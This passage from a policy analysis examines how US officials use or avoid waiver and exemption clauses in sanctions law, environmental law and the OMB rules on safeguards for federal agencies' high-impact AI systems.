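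Who signs a waiver also affects whether a court can overturn it. Federal law lets courts set aside an agency's decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, but the Supreme Court has held that the President is not an agency for this purpose. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it added that when a statute leaves a decision to the President's discretion, courts cannot review how he used it. Lower courts have disagreed about whether this protection also covers an official to whom the President has delegated the decision. Under the invented AI clause, a waiver signed by the agency's director would therefore be easier to challenge than one signed by the President.

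When courts do review a national-security finding, they seldom question the reasons for it. *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) concerned a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, issued under a statute that required the President to find that their entry would harm American interests. The Supreme Court observed that the President had explained his order in more detail than earlier orders under the same provision, and declined to consider whether the explanation was persuasive. A requirement to give reasons may therefore protect a decision in court more than it restrains the person making it.

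Judges are much more willing to decide how far a waiver power extends than whether a waiver meets a standard such as "vital". A 2003 law lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student loans during a national emergency. The Biden administration cited the pandemic and used this law to try to cancel about $430 billion of debt. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a power to waive or modify rules did not allow the Secretary to rewrite the whole scheme. The majority did not need to dispute the emergency. Drafters who want judges to enforce a limit should therefore put it in the scope of the power, for example by listing the duties an official may waive, instead of relying on a demanding word such as "vital".

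### Declining to make a finding

Many rules take effect only after an official finds that some event has happened. An official who does not want such a rule to apply may be able to avoid it without a waiver by not making the finding.

On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. American law banned most aid to the government of any country where the military had deposed the elected leader in a coup, and at the time the ban had no waiver clause. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in military aid. Cutting off that aid would have reduced US influence with the new rulers and might have endangered Egypt's peace with Israel. Three weeks later the State Department announced that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that deciding would not be in the national interest.

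The ban set no deadline for a finding and assigned nobody to make one, so this reading was at least arguable. The administration held back some aircraft, tanks and other aid that October, but it did so by choice and could change the terms at any time. In early 2014 Congress passed a special provision that let aid to Egypt continue under conditions.

Congress later added a waiver to the coup ban. This gives officials less reason to avoid finding that a coup has taken place, because they can use the waiver to keep essential programmes going. In October 2023, the State Department formally found that a coup had taken place in Niger, about 11 weeks after the army seized power there. But one case proves little, and the US had much less at stake in Niger than in Egypt.

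The Russia sanctions law of 2017 gives officials similar discretion. Section 231 requires the President to impose sanctions on anyone he determines has knowingly made a "significant transaction" with Russia's defence or intelligence sectors. The statute does not define "significant" or set a deadline for his decision.

The original waiver was very hard to use because the President had to certify, among other things, that Russia had made significant efforts to reduce its cyber intrusions. In 2018 Congress added an easier waiver for countries that were reducing their dependence on Russian weapons.

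Three large buyers of Russia's S-400 air-defence system show how the section has worked.

| Buyer | Deliveries began | American response |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Sanctions on a military purchasing agency in September 2018 |
| Turkey | July 2019 | Sanctions on a defence procurement agency in December 2020 |
| India | Late 2021 | No sanctions or waiver announced in the years that followed |

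China, Turkey and India all bought the same system from the same seller. The only apparent reason to treat the purchase as significant for China and Turkey but not for India is that the US wanted India as a partner against China. A waiver would have been the straightforward way to act on that interest. But the administration would have had to certify facts about India's dealings with Russia and defend them to Congress, and leaving the question open required neither.

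Turkey's case also shows how Congress can close this gap. For 17 months after the first delivery, the administration made no finding that Turkey's purchase was significant. Congress then wrote that finding into the annual defence bill, which gave the President 30 days to impose sanctions. Both houses passed the bill by more than two-thirds, and the administration announced the sanctions three days after the Senate vote. President Trump vetoed the bill for other reasons, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Congress could overcome the *Chadha* problem here, but only by attaching its finding to a bill that nearly everyone wanted to pass.

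A section that leads to few sanctions and no waivers can still have an effect. The State Department argued in early 2018 that the threat of sanctions under section 231 had led governments to abandon several billion dollars' worth of Russian arms purchases. If so, some of the section's most successful cases would not appear in any count of sanctions or waivers. The claim is plausible but hard to check because governments drop arms deals for many reasons.

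Officials can also choose how to classify a case, as American agencies can when they decide whether their own AI systems fall under the stricter safety rules. While Congress was holding up the large arms transfers to the Gulf, for example, the State Department approved 4,221 smaller ones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, each below the value at which it had to notify Congress. The inspector general put their total value since January 2017 at $11.2 billion, more than the emergency declaration covered.

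These transfers averaged under $3 million, and most were probably routine. But some contained components for guided bombs, the same kind of item Congress was holding up in larger sales. In 2018 and 2019 a senior official told the Secretary that the department intended to approve more of them despite the holds. The inspector general found nothing unlawful in this. The department answered that it had never matched its approvals to "informal, non-binding" holds.

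### TikTok and the unenforced deadline

In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would face penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion.

The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, he had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a sale, that the parties had made significant progress, and that binding agreements were in place. Most of the sanctions waivers lack factual conditions like these. Outsiders could have checked at least whether the agreements were in place.

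President Trump took office the day after the deadline. The Supreme Court had just unanimously upheld the law, and there was no binding agreement to certify. Instead of using the extension, he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. He issued four more such orders in April, June and September 2025, the last of which ran into January 2026. A new joint venture took over the American business that month, just over a year after the deadline. The delay was about four times as long as the one extension Congress had allowed.

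The orders alone left app stores exposed to a later lawsuit, which the government can generally bring within five years. To reassure them, the Attorney General wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law and that the government was irrevocably giving up its claims against them. The Attorney General was promising immunity, which a waiver normally provides and nonenforcement does not, even though the conditions for an extension had not been met. Nobody knows whether a court would hold a later administration to those promises.

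There was a case for delay, since shutting down the app would have affected millions of people and the extra time did end in a sale. But Congress had considered how much time a buyer might need and settled on a 90-day extension. The conditions on that extension were strict enough to prevent the President from using it, but they had no effect on whether he set the law aside.

Courts offer little help when officials avoid a waiver by not enforcing the rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An official who does nothing is therefore usually safer than one who grants a written waiver, which someone can challenge.

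### Why a low waiver count can mislead

In the earlier model, an official who can evade a rule at less cost than waiving it leaves no waivers to count. Let *w* be the cost of the waiver and *a* the cost of the alternative, such as making no finding. With benefits again spread evenly from 0 to 100, the share of cases in which the rule does not apply is

(100 − the smaller of *w* and *a*) / 100.

Suppose the alternative costs 60. The table shows what happens as the legislature makes the waiver harder to use.

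| Cost of the waiver | Recorded waivers | Alternative used | Rule set aside in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 59 | 41% | 0% | 41% |
| 90 | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Raising the burden of certification from 40 to 90 eliminates recorded waivers, but the rule still fails to apply in 40% of cases. Stopping at 59 would have reduced that share by almost as much, and the legislature would have received a certification in every case. Above 60, making certification stricter removes the record of these cases without reducing their number. To reduce it further, the legislature has to make the alternative to a waiver harder to use, for example by setting a deadline for the finding or by applying the rule automatically unless someone signs a waiver.

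Real officials do not always have an alternative to a waiver, and the alternatives carry different risks. A president who orders the government not to enforce a famous law faces some criticism and legal risk, while a department that quietly never decides whether a purchase is significant faces much less. The model also leaves out private claimants, such as those under Title III of the Helms-Burton Act. A president who wants to stop their lawsuits has to issue a formal suspension, so the record of these decisions is complete.

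A low count of uses doesn't show that a waiver clause restrains officials well. Officials have used the emergency arms clause on 13 dates, the most of any case here. It is easy to invoke, so they use it openly, and since 1979 they have had to send Congress their reasons each time. Presidents have never used the TikTok extension, but the President set the TikTok deadline aside for a year without certifying anything.

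## Two override clauses in environmental law

Sanctions, arms sales and export controls belong to foreign policy, where Congress and the courts give presidents the most freedom. Officials might be more careful with rules that protect people and wildlife at home, and two American environmental laws make it possible to check. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 lets a committee of senior officials approve a project that could wipe out a species, and the Clean Air Act lets the President excuse a factory from limits on toxic pollution. Both laws call these exemptions, but somebody has to grant each one, so in practice they are waivers or overrides.

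### The Endangered Species Committee

Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must make sure that nothing it builds, funds or permits is likely to jeopardise a protected species or destroy its critical habitat. The agency consults government biologists, who write an opinion on the project. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this duty applied whatever the cost and stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save the snail darter, a small fish. Later that year Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, often called the "God Squad".

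The committee has six permanent members: the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The President adds a member from each affected state.

A federal agency, a state governor or a company that needs a permit can apply for an exemption after biologists find that a project would jeopardise a species. The Secretary of the Interior first checks that the applicant consulted in good faith and looked for alternatives. An administrative law judge then holds a formal hearing, and the Secretary reports to the committee on the evidence.

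At least five members must vote for the exemption in person. They must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that it matters to a whole region or the nation, and that nobody made an irreversible commitment to it during the consultation. They must also find that it is in the public interest and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course of action that would conserve the species.

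The committee must then order measures to reduce the damage, such as breeding the species in captivity or buying habitat for it. The applicant pays for these measures and reports on them every year. None of the sanctions waivers had a fallback obligation like this, designed for the individual case.

### Four decisions since 1978

Al Jazeera's *US exempts Gulf of Mexico oil drillers from endangered species protections* reports that the committee has met four times and that three of those meetings led to an exemption.

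| Date | Project | Main species | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused unanimously |
| January 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Granted, with mitigation |
| May 1992 | 44 timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 sales |
| March 2026 | Oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale | Granted on national security grounds |

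The committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam because even the cost of finishing it exceeded what the dam would be worth. Congress exempted the dam by statute that September, and the Tennessee Valley Authority completed it.

Grayrocks is the best example of the mitigation duty. The dam threatened to reduce the flow of the Platte River in Nebraska, where whooping cranes stop during migration. Its owners had agreed with the state and conservation groups to limit their water use and put $7.5 million into a trust for crane habitat. The committee made that settlement a condition of the exemption. The trust still manages land along the river.

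The timber exemption passed by five votes to two, the narrowest margin the Act allows. Environmental groups alleged that White House staff had privately pressed committee members. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the ban on private contacts during formal hearings covered the President and his staff, and it ordered an inquiry. The new Clinton administration withdrew the application before the matter was settled. The hearing requirement mattered because it gave the court a procedural rule it could enforce without judging the value of protecting the owl.

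This procedure only partly explains why there have been so few decisions. Most projects never need an exemption, because the biologists and the agency agree on changes that let the work go ahead. The conservation scientists Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined more than 88,000 consultations from 2008 to 2015 and found none that had stopped a project.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least every three months to consider applications. It did not meet until 31 March 2026, and then it used a different procedure.

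### The Gulf exemption

Under a separate subsection of the Act, the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Secretary Pete Hegseth sent such a finding on 13 March 2026, and the committee approved the exemption unanimously 18 days later. It was the first exemption on this ground, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*. Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026) reported in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* that it was also the broadest in the law's history.

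The Endangered Species Committee (2026) reasoned that because the national-security subsection applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, the Committee needed no application and did not have to apply the usual standards. It also concluded that it did not have to order mitigation, because the Act makes the "exemption applicant" pay for it and nobody had applied. The oil programme must keep the protective measures that agencies had already built into it, such as those in the biologists' 2025 opinion. But the exemption lasts as long as the drilling does, and the agencies no longer have to consult the biologists. If a survey found fewer whales than expected, the Act would not require anyone to reconsider the measures.

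Hegseth told the committee that Iran was trying to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to OPB's *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (2026). In his written finding, he focused on litigation, citing three lawsuits by environmental groups and arguing that litigation was "beginning to chill oil and gas development", as E&E News' *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption* reported.

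Opponents replied that the Act had not held up any oil. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump officials exempt oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* quotes the president of Defenders of Wildlife saying so, and reports that the government had approved a $5 billion BP project in the Gulf in mid-March, before the exemption. That approval suggests the Act was not blocking new drilling, although a later court ruling might have blocked it. The exemption could harm Rice's whales. Government biologists think only about 50 remain, all in the Gulf.

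The exemption did help the government in court. In June a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, is challenging the exemption itself, arguing in its amended complaint that the committee exceeded its authority (NRDC, 2026). Judges seldom question a national-security finding, so the challengers probably have a better chance if they dispute whether the subsection removes all the other requirements.

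### The Clean Air Act exemption

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers pollutants such as mercury and ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Under section 112(i)(4), the President may exempt a plant from a standard for up to two years after determining that the technology to meet it "is not available" and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. The President can extend each exemption for up to two more years, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*. The President must report each exemption to Congress, but the clause requires no hearing, vote or mitigation.

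No president used the clause before 2025, although it had been in the Act since 1970. For the first 20 years there were few rules to grant exemptions from, because the EPA had regulated only seven pollutants under section 112. In 1990 Congress told the agency to regulate nearly 190, so later presidents had many more opportunities to use the clause. Plants that needed time to install equipment could also get a one-year extension under another part of the section, which may have met most of the demand for exemptions.

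On 12 March 2025 the EPA invited companies covered by nine recent rules to email requests for exemptions by the end of the month. ProPublica's *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (2026) describes about 3,000 pages of the correspondence. The owner of a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin wrote that keeping compliance costs low was important for national security. The President approved the request 11 days later. Two trade groups asked for a blanket exemption for about 640 companies, but the administration required each company to apply individually.

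The EPA said it had "played no role" in the decisions and had only forwarded the emails to the White House. That may explain some of the mistakes. One proclamation listed a Louisiana plant as being in Alabama and also exempted an Alabama plant that may not exist.

President Trump had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico by October 2026, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). The breakdown below comes mostly from *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, a Just Security article by a lawyer for the challengers.

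| Industry | Facilities exempted | Share of industry |
|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power plants | 71 | About a third |
| Chemical plants | 70 | About a third |
| Commercial sterilisers | 40 | Nearly 45% |
| Coke ovens | 11 | All |
| Taconite (iron ore) processing | About 9 | All |
| Copper smelters | 1 | One of two |

The taconite figure is the 202 minus the other industries, and the chemical share assumes slightly more than 200 covered plants. For the first coal list, the American Public Power Association reported 47 facilities while most other sources report 68 plants, possibly because the association counted owners rather than plants.

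The President granted these exemptions in eight proclamations, seven in 2025 and one in July 2026. The EPA had encouraged at least 500 facilities to apply, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Click here to pollute with impunity*, so the invocation rate was no more than about 40%. The approval rate was probably much higher, since ProPublica found few signs of refusals. As of May 2026, the administration had not announced decisions on requests from makers of tyres, lime, and iron and steel. For steel mills, the EPA used a different exemption provision through an interim rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles*.

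### Was the technology available?

The administration argues that the 2024 standards would have forced essential industries to close. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Grants Further Regulatory Relief from Burdensome EPA Restrictions* (2026) warns that shutdowns could make the country more dependent on foreign semiconductors and reduce supplies of sterile medical equipment. It also describes the required technologies as "not commercially viable in many instances". The proclamations likewise define availability in terms of commercial viability, which lets the President consider cost.

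Some requests fit this argument. Formosa Plastics, which makes a plastic used in blood bags, told the EPA that it needed more time to design and install equipment. But the challengers point to coal plants and sterilisers that received exemptions even though their own emissions data showed they could already meet the standards. Some requirements call for regular leak checks rather than new technology. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke ovens would not face "significant immediate compliance challenges", and six weeks later the President determined that the technology was unavailable and exempted all eleven coke plants. A few exemptions may have met the first condition, but it is hard to see how all 202 did.

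While an exemption lasts, a plant must follow the standards that applied before the 2024 rules. How much this protects people depends on what the older standards covered. The taconite industry had no earlier federal limit on mercury.

The two-year limit has also mattered less than it seems to, because the EPA repealed the stricter coal standards in February 2026, before the exemption from them began. According to EPA's *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Energy*, the exemption for coal plants was to run from the compliance date in July 2027 until July 2029. In practice, it let owners stop preparing for the rule in the meantime. The stricter standards will not return in 2029 unless the repeal is undone.

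Earthjustice, which represents groups challenging the coke-oven exemption, calls it a pretext for delaying a rule that the EPA is reconsidering. Congress lets the EPA suspend a rule for only three months during reconsideration, to prevent long delays. The presidential exemption allows a two-year delay and requires less explanation.

### The lawsuits

Environmental and community groups have brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington. The first, over the coal plants, has not produced a ruling on the exemption. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* records that the judge put the case on hold in September 2025 because the EPA was reconsidering the standards, and stayed it in March 2026 after the repeal. The other four, on chemical plants, sterilisers, taconite and coke ovens, are proceeding together on whether a court can review the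 exemptions at all, which was still undecided in August 2026.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act lists the decisions courts may review and that presidential exemptions are not among them. It says that Congress intended to supervise the exemptions itself, through the required reports, and that an exemption "restricts the rights of no one". It also argues that a court reviewing an exemption could consider only whether the President had made the two determinations, not whether they were correct.

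The government also argues that the court has nobody to give orders to, because judges cannot order a president to change a discretionary decision and the exemptions took effect without any EPA action that judges could reverse. Excluding the experts thus left the decisions with less evidence behind them and made them harder to challenge.

The challengers reply that Congress's two conditions would mean nothing if a president could satisfy them just by reciting them. They also argue that exemptions harm people. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of an exempted plant, and the EPA had estimated that the chemical standards would cut the cancer risk from toxic air near those plants by up to 96%.

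In April 2026 Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would require Congress's consent before a president could grant these exemptions.

### Which procedures made a difference

| | Committee: ordinary route | Committee: national security | Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who effectively decides | At least five members | Secretary of Defense | President |
| What they must find | Four findings after a hearing | National security requires it | Technology unavailable and national security interest |
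| Fallback obligation | New measures, paid for by the applicant | Measures already planned | Earlier standards |
| Time limit | Usually none | None | Two years, renewable |
| Use | Three decisions, two grants | One grant | 202 facilities |

The ordinary committee route produced a refusal, a grant with costly conditions and a partial grant that ran into trouble in court. Members evidently treated the findings as real questions, unlike those who issued the child-soldier certifications or the embassy waivers. The members came from departments with different interests and had evidence from someone other than the applicant. Three cases are too few to tell which of these features mattered more.

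The Clean Air Act clause shows that rare use does not prove an override is legally hard to invoke. In the earlier model's terms, the legal cost of invoking it was always low, yet no president did so for 55 years. Perhaps they saw little benefit in using it, or thought that overruling the EPA's technical judgement would look bad. Neither reason was part of the law, so a president who saw things differently was not bound by them.

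The Gulf case is better evidence about procedure, because the same administration had two routes to the same exemption. The ordinary route required a hearing, findings on alternatives, and new mitigation, so the administration chose the one that required a letter from the Secretary of Defense. A demanding procedure protects a rule only if there is no easier way to get the same exemption.

These two laws show that waivers can be used heavily outside foreign policy. But nearly all of that use came from one administration in about 15 months, and it relied on national security as its justification under both laws. The cases are therefore closer to one observation than two, and they cannot show how another president would have used the same powers.

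## Waivers in the US government's rules for its own use of AI

Since 2024, most US federal agencies have had to apply safeguards to AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using any system that lacks them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, but must report the waiver and publish a summary of the reasons. Agencies also publish yearly lists of the AI they use, so outsiders can look for cases in which officials avoided the safeguards without a waiver.

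The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. In 2024 OMB issued the first version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually known by its number, M-24-10. President Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system probably could not rely on it in court.

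### The systems and the safeguards

The safeguards apply when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, job, health or access to public services. M-24-10 called such systems rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and M-25-21 calls them all *high-impact*. Both memoranda exclude the intelligence agencies. M-25-21 also excludes AI in national security systems, and some military AI has its own waiver rules.

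Each memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be covered, such as diagnosing patients, hiring and identifying criminal suspects. In 2024 the presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" these decisions. Since 2025 it has applied only to AI that serves as a principal basis for them.

Suppose a program scores job applicants from 1 to 100, and an official looks at the scores before choosing. If the scores significantly influenced the choice, the agency had to presume in 2024 that the program was covered and justify any decision that it wasn't. Under the 2025 wording, the official can say that her own judgement was the principal basis for the choice, and the presumption then doesn't apply.

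M-25-21 requires seven safeguards for high-impact systems. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which must be reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep it under human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and take feedback from users and the public. M-24-10 had nine safeguards for every covered system and six more for rights-impacting ones. M-25-21 dropped some of these, including the duty to let people choose a human alternative where practicable.

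### The waiver and the extension

M-25-21 kept the 2024 waiver clause almost unchanged. The chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a specific system after assessing that system's risks and finding in writing that the safeguard would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply if testing meant switching off a flood-warning system during the storm season.

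The officer cannot delegate this decision, must send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver or state that it has none.

This standard is more specific than the national-interest standards in sanctions law because the officer has to study the system in question. But the waiver has no end date, and nothing in the memorandum ends it if the officer fails to sign the yearly certification. No fallback obligation replaces the waived safeguards, although any safeguards the officer has not waived still apply. OMB receives the report but has no express power to reject the waiver.

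M-24-10 also offered an extension, which had several features that the waiver lacks. OMB, which is outside the agency, decided whether to grant it. The agency had to explain why it could not comply in time, how it would limit the risks in the meantime, and how it planned to eventually comply. An extension could last at most a year past the 1 December 2024 deadline, and OMB said it would not renew any.

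Agencies had listed 227 covered uses of AI by 16 December 2024, and 206 of them (about 91%) had received extensions, according to the federal CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 145 of the 227, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). Even if all 145 had extensions, at least 61 of the other 82 uses (74%) did too, so extensions were also common outside that department.

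The 2024 inventory later grew to 351 covered uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The 206 extensions belong to the shorter December list, so they should be compared with its total of 227.

The safeguards that agencies most often asked to postpone were independent evaluations, measures against newly discovered risks, and impact assessments. An agency that hasn't done an impact assessment hasn't systematically worked out how its system could harm people, so its account of how it will limit the harm during the extension is less reliable.

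The deadline came only eight months after the memorandum, so many agencies may have needed more time. OMB also considered whether refusing an extension would interrupt critical government services. Switching off a system that a hospital relies on would be a severe penalty for missing paperwork, so OMB was probably reluctant to do it. The *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* does not report how many requests OMB refused, so the approval rate is unknown.

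M-25-21 replaced the old memorandum while the extensions were running, so OMB never had to decide whether to keep its promise not to renew them. The longest extensions would have ended on 1 December 2025, but M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply the new safeguards. It offered no further extension, so agencies had to comply, waive a safeguard or stop using the system.

### The deadline of April 2026

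Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They placed another 110 in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not to be", as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes. Agencies thus decided that about a fifth of the 555 uses in these two groups were not high-impact.

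Departments differed widely in how often they labeled their AI uses high-impact. Veterans Affairs applied the label to 215 of its 367 uses (59%), while the rest of the government applied it to about 7%. NASA applied it to one of its 425 uses and explained that most of its systems were still in research.

In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on how 28 agencies handled the risk management deadline. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every system that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.

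Other agencies kept using systems without all the safeguards. NASA had not finished the independent review or the monitoring plans for its one high-impact use. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

Most agencies' lists did not mention waivers, and the Energy Department was one of the few with one in use, according to FedScoop. It had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the department had labelled the tool not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

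The Energy Department avoided the safeguards for two other systems, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, by changing their label from high-impact to not high-impact in April. The EPA did the same with a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, because a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The memorandum is supposed to let agencies fix such mistakes. But an agency that relabels a system just as the safeguards fall due has an obvious incentive to decide that they don't apply.

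The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not published updated lists by the time of FedScoop's report. Homeland Security had gone through two government shutdowns since the previous October, but it had a year's notice.

### Homeland Security's revised list

Homeland Security published its list in July. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had generally filled in the missing safeguard entries, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had also changed the status of several systems.

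| System | Change | Reason given | Safeguard entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection's mobile identity service for travellers | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | None | Deleted |
| Visa applicant database with facial recognition | Downgraded from high-impact | Works as a search tool, not as a principal basis for decisions | Not reported |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) licence-plate tool | Deployed to pilot | None | Deleted |
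| Transportation Security Administration screening tool | Upgraded to high-impact | None | Added |

The change to the licence-plate tool matters because M-25-21 added an exemption for pilots. A pilot does not need the safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards "where practicable".

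The exemption makes sense for small trials, which let an agency learn how a system behaves before relying on it. But the memorandum doesn't limit how long a pilot can last or how many people it can involve. The exemption also covers only pilots for "a proposed AI use case". The department says the licence-plate tool had been in operation since September 2025, so it is hard to see how it could still be a proposal in July 2026.

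Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop that Customs and Border Protection had "done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". The reporting rules may offer a more innocent explanation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to fill in the safeguard entries only for fully deployed, high-impact uses, so an agency that stops classing a system as high-impact, or calls it a pilot, no longer has to complete them. The deletions still leave the public less able to judge whether the new label is right.

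Some of the other changes reduced the risk. ICE retired a system, in use since 2019, that scored immigrants on how likely they were to evade the authorities, and a program for screening job applications that it had introduced only in January. If a safeguard deadline leads an agency to drop a system it could not defend, the rule has worked without a waiver. ICE did not say whether the deadline was the reason.

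### Why there were so few waivers

Many high-impact systems did not need a waiver in April because they were not in full use. Veterans Affairs counted 215 high-impact uses, of which only about 90 were deployed. The others were at stages where the safeguards were not yet due, were pilots that might be exempt, or had been retired. The invocation rate should therefore exclude them, but there were so few waivers that the rate is probably close to zero either way.

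Real compliance explains part of the rest. Veterans Affairs, which has by far the most high-impact systems, completed its entries. But the department reported them itself, and eight of the nine questions on OMB's form are multiple-choice or tick-box. Brookings found in mid-April that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some of the required information. Some agencies were still updating their lists, and missing information does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Still, NASA and the EPA recorded safeguards as unfinished on systems they were using, and FedScoop reported no waiver from either agency for those systems.

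The narrow definition also excluded some systems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Agencies kept the label on 175 (85%) of the uses they had called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and dropped it from 32. For more than half of the 32, they argued that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department uses in law enforcement, and one of the 32 helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Eight other uses gained the label.

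These figures suggest that the definition changed the status of a minority of known systems, but they don't measure how many new systems agencies never labelled. The high-impact share of all listed uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because NASA added about 400 uses, mostly for research. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

The effect of the definition may grow. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). The agency reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic behind the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. Its chief information officer complained that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

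That reading works if the official reviews each case independently, but an official with 500 applications and an AI summary of each may not. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the guidance generally a positive step because it is clear. But he objected that a tool that recommends candidates will probably have a large influence on who gets the job, and agencies can now use it without the safeguards.

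Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover far more systems, including some trivial ones, so it would need lighter safeguards or a workable waiver.

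In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The agency had paid the software company Palantir $300,000 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers had left the pilot off the public list of AI uses and said it was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 presumes that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, had already found that the SBA did not consistently publish its uses of AI.

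The third explanation is that officials had easier ways to avoid the safeguards than a waiver. The table compares the routes under M-25-21.

| | Waiver | Not-high-impact decision | Pilot exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief AI officer personally | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer | Chief AI officer certifies |
| What they must find | One of two grounds, from a risk assessment | The system does not meet the definition | Limited scale and duration |
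| Report to OMB | Within 30 days, with evidence | On request | No separate report |
| Safeguards that remain | Those not waived | None | All, "where practicable" |

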